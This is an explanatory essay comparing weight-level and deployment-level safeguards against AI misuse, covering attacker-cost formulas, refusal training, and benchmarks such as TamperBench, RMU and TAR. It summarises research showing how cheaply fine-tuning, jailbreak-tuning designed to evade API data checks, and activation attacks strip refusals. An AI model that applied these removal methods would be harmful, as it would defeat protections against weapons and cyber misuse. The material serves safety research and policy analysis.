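# Should nonproliferation safeguards live in model weights, in deployment infrastructure, or in both?

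## The two kinds of safeguard and how to count an attacker's cost

Nonproliferation safeguards are the measures that AI developers take to keep their models from helping people make biological weapons or break into computers. Some are trained into the model. Others operate outside it, including filters on its inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and staff who close accounts that look dangerous. Both kinds work together while the developer runs the model on its own machines, but if the developer publishes the model as a file that anyone can download, only the safeguards trained into it come with it.

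Developers and governments therefore have to decide where to put their effort, and the decision has become more pressing because downloadable models have improved. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

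### Weights, training and release

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model and alter it.

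The first stage of training, called pre-training, uses text from across the internet and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model gets most of its knowledge from this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it needs much less computing. Developers use it to make a model polite, good at law or unwilling to discuss explosives. An outsider who has the weights can fine-tune the model to discuss explosives again.

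Outsiders get very different amounts of access. Bengio and colleagues lay out seven levels, from models that nobody outside the company can touch to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. In between come access through an app, access through a programming interface (API), an API that also lets customers fine-tune, and weights for download. Two terms cover most of this range:

- A hosted model is one that users reach only through a provider's servers, by an app or an API.
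- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. People often call such models "open source", although most of their developers keep the data and training code to themselves.

The distinction is slightly less clear for fine-tuning APIs, because customers can change a hosted model's behaviour without holding the weights. Researchers have removed safeguards this way, but the provider still decides which training jobs to accept and can close the account.

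### Where each safeguard sits

A weight-level safeguard is a protection built into a model's weights through training. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in the weights. A user may still get at that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass the refusal. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or an ability that the model already has. In data filtering, the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

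Deployment-level safeguards run outside the model. A classifier is a separate model or probe that estimates whether an input or output is dangerous and can block it. Account monitoring looks for patterns of misuse across many conversations, which a single prompt may not reveal. KYC ("know your customer") means checking who a user is before granting access.

Keeping the weights secret is a further measure, and the others partly depend on it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates deployment mitigations, which make misuse of a running system less likely, from security mitigations, which make theft of the weights less likely. The security mitigations are meant to protect the deployment mitigations, since a thief could remove many safeguards simply by fine-tuning the stolen model.

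| Safeguard | Where it sits | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | Anyone who holds the weights and can fine-tune or edit them |
| Unlearning | Weights | The same people, if the training only suppressed the knowledge |
| Data filtering | Weights, as missing knowledge | Nobody, but a holder of the weights can try to teach the missing material, and a user can supply it in a prompt |
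| Classifier | Software around the model | Whoever runs the model: the provider if hosted, the downloader if not |
| Account monitoring and bans | Provider's servers | The provider; a private copy has no accounts |
| KYC | Provider's sign-up process | The provider; a private copy has no sign-up |
| Security of the weights | Developer's network and premises | The developer, by publishing, or a thief who gets in |

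### What publication changes

In a hosted service, a prompt goes to the provider's servers, where one classifier may inspect it before the model does and another may inspect the model's answer before the user sees it. The user can reach the model only through those servers. Someone who downloads the model runs its weights in software of their own choosing, which passes the prompt to the model and displays the answer. That software contains no classifier unless they add one, so leaving the filter out requires no attack and no skill beyond running the model.

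In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, though they think developers should often publish such tools anyway. A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model wants a working filter and will keep it. The filter has some value because it protects people who choose to use it, but it does not prevent the misuse that nonproliferation is meant to stop.

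Weight-level safeguards travel with the file, but an attacker can tamper with the model by changing its weights or internal activity to undo them. Fine-tuning is the best-known method. Tamper resistance is how much work tampering takes before the unwanted ability returns. Casper and colleagues do not expect it ever to be absolute. They write that a determined person can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make the job onerous. They also point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Counting the attacker's cost follows fairly directly from their position, because if we asked only whether somebody can remove a safeguard, the answer would always be yes.

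Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version for everyone who used the service. It gave up that option with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, the model was being downloaded more than three million times a month from one hosting site, and no company can change or withdraw those copies. A site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a more determined misuser will find a copy that someone else saved or posted elsewhere. The developer can also offer a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

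Stealing a model's weights would have much the same effect as publishing them, except that the thief might get a company's most capable model and the developer might not know. Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Since a developer cannot take a release back, it has to judge the danger beforehand. The usual measure is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A model that can do only what ten others do adds little. But Bengio and colleagues warn that several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together raise the total a long way.

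Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". Developers of closed models rely on training, classifiers and enforced usage rules, but in their judgment none of the three gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. Bengio and colleagues are only somewhat more confident in safeguards on hosted models. They report that attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often, and that several imperfect layers together may provide protection that no single layer can. Open-weight models lack most of those layers.

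### What "nonproliferation" means

The term "nonproliferation" comes from nuclear policy, where it covers the treaties and inspections that keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied it to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, summarises their plan as three pillars: tracking advanced chips to stop them from spreading, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building technical safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack. The plan aims to keep such models from terrorists and other rogue actors. *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses rivalry between great powers separately, proposing deterrence by threat of sabotage.

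For safeguards, it is useful to define nonproliferation narrowly, as keeping weapons-relevant AI help from spreading. This covers all of the third pillar and the part of the second that concerns who holds the weights. Policy writers often use the term more broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses it to cover export controls and security against both foreign adversaries and rogue actors. One of its research questions is whether anyone can train a highly capable system that is safe to release openly because nobody can fine-tune or jailbreak it into doing dangerous work.

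By 2026 the idea had reached governments. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol with China to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The agreement the two countries reached in September was narrower than a protocol on access. It was for a channel to handle AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

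On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Open or Closed*, a discussion programme of the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations (NCUSCR), describes the order as the first to treat a frontier model itself, rather than the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. The government later lifted the order. Anthropic could comply only because the models were hosted; no order could have switched off copies that people had already downloaded. For open models, *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte 2026), written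 for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that policy has yet to catch up with their spread among malicious non-state groups.

Critics such as Toner doubt that nonproliferation can last. She argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly after somebody first reaches it, even though the cost of training the very best model keeps rising. The ability to help a novice make a known pathogen is one such fixed level. A regime that tried to keep that ability from spreading forever would have to monitor more and more people who need less and less equipment, and she thinks it would end up both invasive and ineffective. She proposes instead treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period for strengthening defences such as disease monitoring and power grid security.

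Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear controls could target enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. They estimate that nonproliferation gains a few months at most. They would put the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, as they had already urged in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the institute.

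Neither criticism makes safeguards pointless. Toner favours measures that delay when a dangerous ability becomes common, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They dispute how long the delay lasts and how much freedom to give up for it. A safeguard that makes misuse expensive for six months may be well worth having if somebody makes use of that time.

### Four tiers of attacker

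How much delay a safeguard buys depends on who is trying to get past it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users do not change weights. They run a model with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
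- Skilled developers have a single machine for AI work and use public tools for fine-tuning and model editing. One such tool is LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, edit it, build agents on top of it and tune the complete system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing on the scale of the developer's own team.

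Tse and colleagues warn against assuming that a safeguard that defeats the first two tiers on the list leaves only a handful of dangerous people. A professional team can strip the safeguards once and post the result, and ordinary users can then run the stripped copy with no more skill than it takes to download a file.

However, the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power to run, let alone fine-tune, so a free copy is of little use to someone with only a laptop. Tse and colleagues also mention this limit, and they expect the risk from the biggest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Smaller models don't have that protection, and someone without the hardware to use a large model may be able to rent it.

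### Two cost formulas

Attacker cost is the money, computing, skill and time needed to obtain dangerous help despite the safeguards. Two simple formulas show how its structure differs between hosted and open-weight models.

Take the hosted model first. An attacker spends labour worth *a* on each attempt. With probability *b* the provider notices and bans the account, and a new one costs *k*. An average attempt therefore costs *a + b·k*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/*s* attempts on average, which gives:

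cost per success = (*a* + *b*·*k*) / *s*

With an open-weight model the attacker, or somebody else, pays a one-off cost *R* to remove the safeguard. If *N* uses share the stripped copy, each carries *R/N* of that cost. Every use also has a running cost *h*, mostly computing:

cost per use = *R*/*N* + *h*

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose each attempt on the hosted model takes $50 of labour and has a 0.8 chance of a ban, a new account costs $100, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. An average attempt then costs $50 + (0.8 × $100) = $130, and a success costs $130 / 0.05 = $2,600. Now suppose that stripping the open model of its safeguards costs $5,000, and that the stripped model is used 100 times at a running cost of $20 per use. Each use then costs ($5,000 / 100) + $20 = $70.

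| Invented case | Hosted, per success | Open, per use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $2,600 | $70 |
| A new account costs $1,000 instead of $100 | $17,000 | $70 |
| One attempt in 100 succeeds instead of one in 20 | $13,000 | $70 |
| Removing the safeguard costs $50,000 instead of $5,000 | $2,600 | $520 |
| 10,000 uses share the stripped copy instead of 100 | $2,600 | $20.50 |
| Only one use | $2,600 | $5,020 |

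An attacker using a hosted model incurs a new cost for every success, so a provider that improves its classifier or identity checks raises the cost of all later attempts. With an open model, the developer can influence only *R*, and only before release. Even a tenfold increase in *R* makes little difference if enough people share the stripped copy, because the average cost still falls towards *h*. Someone who finds a free stripped copy incurs only *h* from the start. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) counts the same low cost as an advantage of models without dangerous capabilities, because their users pay only for computing.

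The last row of the table shows the opposite result. The hypothetical open model costs a lone attacker more for a single use, but less from the second use on. Sharing accounts for most of the difference in the comparison, more than any difference in the strength of the safeguards.

### What the formulas leave out

The two results are in different units. The $70 is the cost per use of a stripped model, and a use can fail too, because the model may be wrong or may lack the knowledge. If only half the uses gave a correct answer, the cost would be $140 per success. Data filtering makes such failures more likely. If a model was never trained on the subject, removing its refusals yields a model that answers but gives little useful information, and *R* must then include the cost of training it on the subject.

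The hosted formula also assumes that every success needs fresh effort. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a guarded model to answer nearly all the harmful questions in a domain. Whoever finds one can reuse or share it without repeating the work, so the cost has the same form as in the open formula. However, the provider can still notice the method and block it, which caps *N*.

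Both formulas count expertise only as a price, in the symbols *a* and *R*, but a person planning a biological attack may have no safe way to hire an expert. For ordinary users without a stripped copy, removing a safeguard may be closer to impossible than to a $5,000 expense. The formulas also leave out the materials, specialised equipment and hands-on know-how that Kapoor and Narayanan list as obstacles a biological attacker would still face after getting knowledge from a model.

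The cost formula also leaves out detection and arrest, and this omission makes hosted safeguards look weaker than they are. The term *b·k* counts getting caught only as the price of a new account. But a provider that has checked a customer's identity and kept the conversations may be able to give the police a name, and someone who fears prison will stop long before spending $2,600. The developer has no such record of someone who downloads the model and runs it on a private machine.

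Finally, neither formula accounts for time. The hosted price limits access to an ability only until someone publishes an open-weight model that offers it. After that, the attacker can take the cheaper route, which costs $70 on the invented figures.

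## Refusal training in downloadable models, as tested by TamperBench

Refusal training is the natural weight-level safeguard to examine first because it is so common. Developers do it after pre-training, when they turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

The developer starts with example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants, and for a harmful prompt that answer is a refusal. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise

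loss = −log *p*(answer | prompt)

where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the example answer. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 (with natural logarithms). At 90% it is 0.1, and there is little left to adjust. The formula works the same way whatever the example answer contains, so compliant answers in place of the refusals would train the model to comply.

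The next step is preference training, in which each prompt has two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is usually the refusal. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models of that name, describes both steps. Meta's preference step was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate model learns to score answers and the main model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Some newer recipes skip the scoring model and train on the pairs directly, as in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model whose preference data include safety prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo recipe with 2.1 million example answers and then 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. The training set in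 *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) is much smaller, with 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset.

Both steps change when the model answers, and neither is designed to remove what it learned in pre-training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models trained to decline questions they could not answer, and then to decline harmful requests, kept their general ability and factual accuracy. Reversing the order damaged both, so refusal training can reduce ability, but it can also work without doing so.

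*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares the dangerous capabilities of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after researchers removed the safeguards. Removing them exposed capabilities that the refusals had hidden, and the difference was greater in larger models. A developer that tests only the safeguarded version will therefore underestimate the dangerous capabilities of the model it is about to release.

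Refusal training also makes models less useful to honest users. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, find that models learn to associate refusal with wording common in the harmful training examples and then refuse harmless requests that share it.

### The early removals

In October 2023, two groups showed how little it took to undo this training. For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on small sets of harmful examples and tested them on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ten examples raised the share of Llama-2-7b-Chat's answers rated most harmful from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 examples raised it to 80%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, ten examples raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. As far as Qi and colleagues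 could tell, the job did not set off OpenAI's checks on training data.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest model in Meta's Llama 2-Chat family to remove its refusals, using one graphics processor (GPU) and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the altered copy refused five. The score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, went from 0.62 to 0.63, so removing the refusals did not visibly harm the model's abilities.

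By July 2024, the cost of removing refusal training had fallen to less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (a parameter is roughly one weight) and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version, according to *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024). Volkov estimates that removal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The work also produces an add-on file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. In the cost formula, *R* was a few dollars and *N* was unlimited.

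Those prices apply to older models, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 need far more computing to fine-tune. But the number of examples needed has stayed small. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including hosted Gemini and GPT models, without any harmful training material. A provider that screens customers' training data for dangerous content would have found little.

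### How TamperBench works

These studies used different models, test questions and judges, so it is hard to tell which defences are better. Developers of defences have also tended to test their own work too gently. Casper and colleagues noted that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the best defences last for several hundred.

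Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, set out to fix this with a common test. They took 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were base models, fresh from pre-training, and others had been through post-training, the stage that includes refusal training. Several were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an extra defence against tampering. Each model faced nine threats:

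- Two harmless adaptations, one by full fine-tuning and one by the cheaper LoRA. They stand in for accidents.
- Three overt attacks with harmful examples: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and fine-tuning in another language.
- Three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to give way to a particular style of jailbreak. Other researchers had devised these to slip past the checks on fine-tuning APIs.
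- One attack that leaves the weights alone and interferes with the model's internal representation of the prompt while it runs.

An attack can fail because the tester chose poor settings, such as too short a training run. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and threat, using software that picks new settings based on earlier results. With eight threats and 21 models, that comes to 6,720 runs. The exception was the attack on internal representations, which used fixed settings because each run used seven or eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning run.

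After each trial, TamperBench measured safety with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automated judge. The judge's score reflects whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was, and it runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful answers. TamperBench measured retained ability with 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

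For each pairing, TamperBench then discarded every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy had dropped by more than 10% and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this limit, the results would be misleading. Under full fine-tuning with harmful examples, the settings that maximised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score also lowered its accuracy by about 41 percentage points, leaving a model that would comply with almost any request but be of little use to an attacker.

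### Which models and defences held best

Refusal training did not hold up under tampering in any of the 21 models TamperBench tested. In the paper's August 2026 revision, every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. In an earlier version, every worst-case score was above 0.68. Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most effective threat in that version. LoRA attacks, which need less compute than full fine-tuning, did at least as well on 14 of the 21 models, so an attacker gained little by using more compute.

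The averages differed. The table gives mean StrongREJECT scores across the malicious threats in the revised version, computed with a small scoring model that researchers can run themselves.

| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
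| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, with contrastive training | – | 0.70 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, with TAR | – | 0.41 |

Post-training made the Qwen models somewhat harder to corrupt and the Llama models easier. After tampering, the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused equally often, about 10% of the time, but the post-trained one gave more detailed and convincing harmful answers. Meta had trained it to follow instructions well, and it kept that skill after the attack. Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version but gave worse answers, so the low scores of the smallest models are not evidence of safety.

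TAR, a defence that simulates attacks during training, did best by a wide margin. After malicious tampering, the model with TAR still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But its worst-case score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and it had lost much of its general ability before any tampering. It scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other ready-made defended models scored at least 40%. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but regrading them raised the score only to 24%.

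The contrastive method, also called Triplet, trains a model to represent harmful prompts so similarly that it cannot give each a detailed answer. It was the leading defence in the earlier version of the paper, where it cut the average malicious score by 0.25 without much loss of ability. In the revision it did no better than the undefended model according to the main judge, and only 0.06 better according to the scoring model used in the table, most likely because the attacks were stronger. The earlier attacks used as few as 64 harmful examples, or hid them in data that was 98% harmless, because an attacker has to do this to get past a provider's checks. The revised attacks used 1,350 examples, all harmful, which someone with a private copy of the weights can do because no provider checks the data.

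Even in the earlier version, Triplet lowered the worst case by only 0.01. The worst case matters more than the average for nonproliferation. A defence that lowers the average makes an attacker try more methods and settings before one works, but this raises *R* only for whoever strips the model first.

These results come from small models and general harmful requests, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a model could give useful help with a weapon. They do show that training failed to make refusals durable. *TamperTest*, a second test framework from 2026 that tracks a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, also finds failures in existing defences.

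### Tampering without training

A model that resists fine-tuning can still be unsafe to publish. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised harmful compliance in safeguarded models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96% without any fine-tuning. Eight of TamperBench's nine threats involve fine-tuning, and the ninth had comparatively mild effects on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the earlier version, so someone could reasonably have concluded from the benchmark that resistance to fine-tuning made a model fairly safe to publish.

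Resistance to fine-tuning is therefore only part of tamper resistance. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reaches the same conclusion from tests of three other open-weight models, one of which had a safeguard meant to ruin the model if anyone fine-tuned it for harm. It recommends that developers test prompts, internal activity and weights before release. A defence that makes fine-tuning ten times as expensive adds nothing to *R* if the attacker has a cheaper method that doesn't require fine-tuning.

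### Casual misuse and accidents

Refusal training still limits what people can get from an open-weight model they haven't modified. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model refused 95% of harmful questions before Lermen and colleagues altered it. Kuo and colleagues found that an unmodified copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with between 5% and 13% of plain harmful requests, depending on the test set. Someone who asks on impulse, or a teenager using an app built on the model, will usually get a refusal.

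This is laboratory evidence, and there seems to be no field study of how many would-be misusers give up after being refused. The protection also varies between models. In the earlier version of the benchmark, Mistral-7B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.65 before any tampering. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models and reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, start with weaker refusals than ordinary instruction-tuned models.

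One simple published jailbreak reduced the refusal rate of the Llama 2-Chat models to between 35% and 55%. A casual misuser may also find a copy of a model with its refusals already removed. Volkov notes that a good one for Llama 3 70B was publicly available after 20 days. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 pilot study of how models respond to terrorist misuse, reports poor results overall and almost no guardrails in open-weight models altered to remove refusals.

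An unmodified model will decline most harmful requests that reach it through a careless product, but many companies fine-tune a model before they use it, which can accidentally weaken its refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a common dataset of harmless instructions, its rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, but only to 19.7% when they mixed 500 safety examples into the same data. A well-meaning company can add such examples and retest the model's refusals before launch.

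## Unlearning and tamper-resistant training, from RMU to TAR

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, and a short fine-tuning run can recover it. In 2024 researchers tried to remove the knowledge from finished models, and then to train models so that fine-tuning would not restore it.

### A test of hazardous knowledge

Researchers who try to remove knowledge from a model need a way to check that it is gone. Most later work uses the test that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop.

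Because the questions had to be safe to publish, the academics and consultants who wrote them asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as a precursor or a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public set is a reasonable stand-in for the private one.

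A low score is more informative to a developer than a high one. It probably means the model lacks knowledge that a weapons project would need, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a workable plan.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It acts on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. The developer collects a "forget" set of hazardous text, here biology papers and computer security documents, and a "retain" set of ordinary text, here Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning then minimises a loss with two terms:

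forget loss = average of ‖a(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The symbols mean the following:

- a(t) is the activation for token t, at one chosen layer, in the model under training.
- a₀(t) is the activation for the same token and layer in an unchanged copy of the original model.
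- u is a random direction, a vector of length 1 that the developer draws once and then keeps fixed.
- c sets how far to push activations in that direction.
- α sets how much the retain loss counts.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two vectors.

The forget loss is lowest when every token in hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activation, which later layers process poorly. The retain loss is zero when ordinary text produces exactly the same activations as before. RMU also takes little compute, because it calculates the loss at a single layer and changes the weights of only three.

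The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU. MMLU again measures general ability. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
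| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Older unlearning methods did much worse. SCRUB, for example, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8%, while cutting its MMLU score by seven points and its score on a conversation test from 7.33 to 1.43.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge from models treated with CUT, an earlier version of the method. They trained simple probes to read the right answers from the activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak search, run on two questions, jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one GPU.

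The method also damages some harmless knowledge. CUT sharply lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security, subjects that doctors and defenders need to know. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single term from the forget set can make an unlearned model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. The paper compares such terms to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model, and proposes adding random noise as a remedy.

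Li and colleagues intended RMU for hosted models. A provider could make a model unlearn hazardous material before offering it to the public, so that a successful jailbreak would expose little, and could give vetted virologists and security professionals the original model. RMU offers little protection against attackers who can change the weights.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed making fine-tuning attacks part of the training. They named the method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It is the same defence that had the lowest average harmfulness score in TamperBench. Applied to hazardous knowledge, it works as follows:

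1. Unlearn the hazardous material by an ordinary method. TAR uses one similar to RMU, except that it pushes each token's activation towards its own random direction.
2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. At intervals during the attack, measure how well the copy can predict hazardous text.
4. Calculate what change to the copy's weights would have made those predictions less certain.
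5. Apply that change to the original weights, together with a second change that preserves ordinary ability, and discard the copy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, in this case 750 times.

The objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ), D₁)] + λ₂ · K(θ, D₂)

- θ is the set of weights that the developer will publish.
- attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack.
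- E is the average over attacks drawn from a collection that the developer chooses.
- D₁ is hazardous text and D₂ is ordinary text.
- T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is uncertain about hazardous text.
- K is the retain loss. It adds the model's usual error in predicting ordinary text to the squared distance between its activations and those of the model after step 1.
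- λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. For biology they were 4 and 1.

T is the negative of entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With four possible tokens, a model that gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17. A model that gives each of the four 25% has an entropy of 1.39, the highest possible value, and its prediction carries no information.

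Choosing T to maximise entropy eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried the more obvious choice, maximising the attacker's own training loss, but that loss spiked in the first few steps and stayed low afterwards, so an attacker only had to keep training.

Doing step 4 exactly would take a great deal of computation, because it requires tracing how each original weight affects the result of 64 further training steps. TAR approximates it by applying the correction for the attacked copy directly to the original weights. Even so, TAR runs 750 rounds of 64 steps, or 48,000 steps of simulated attack, and training an 8-billion-parameter model took eight high-end GPUs. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation.

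### TAR's results and their price

The conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and computer security. The table gives accuracy in percent. Ordinary ability is the MMLU score excluding subjects related to the hazard.

| Subject | Defence | Ordinary ability | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
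|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Computer security | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Computer security | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Computer security | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

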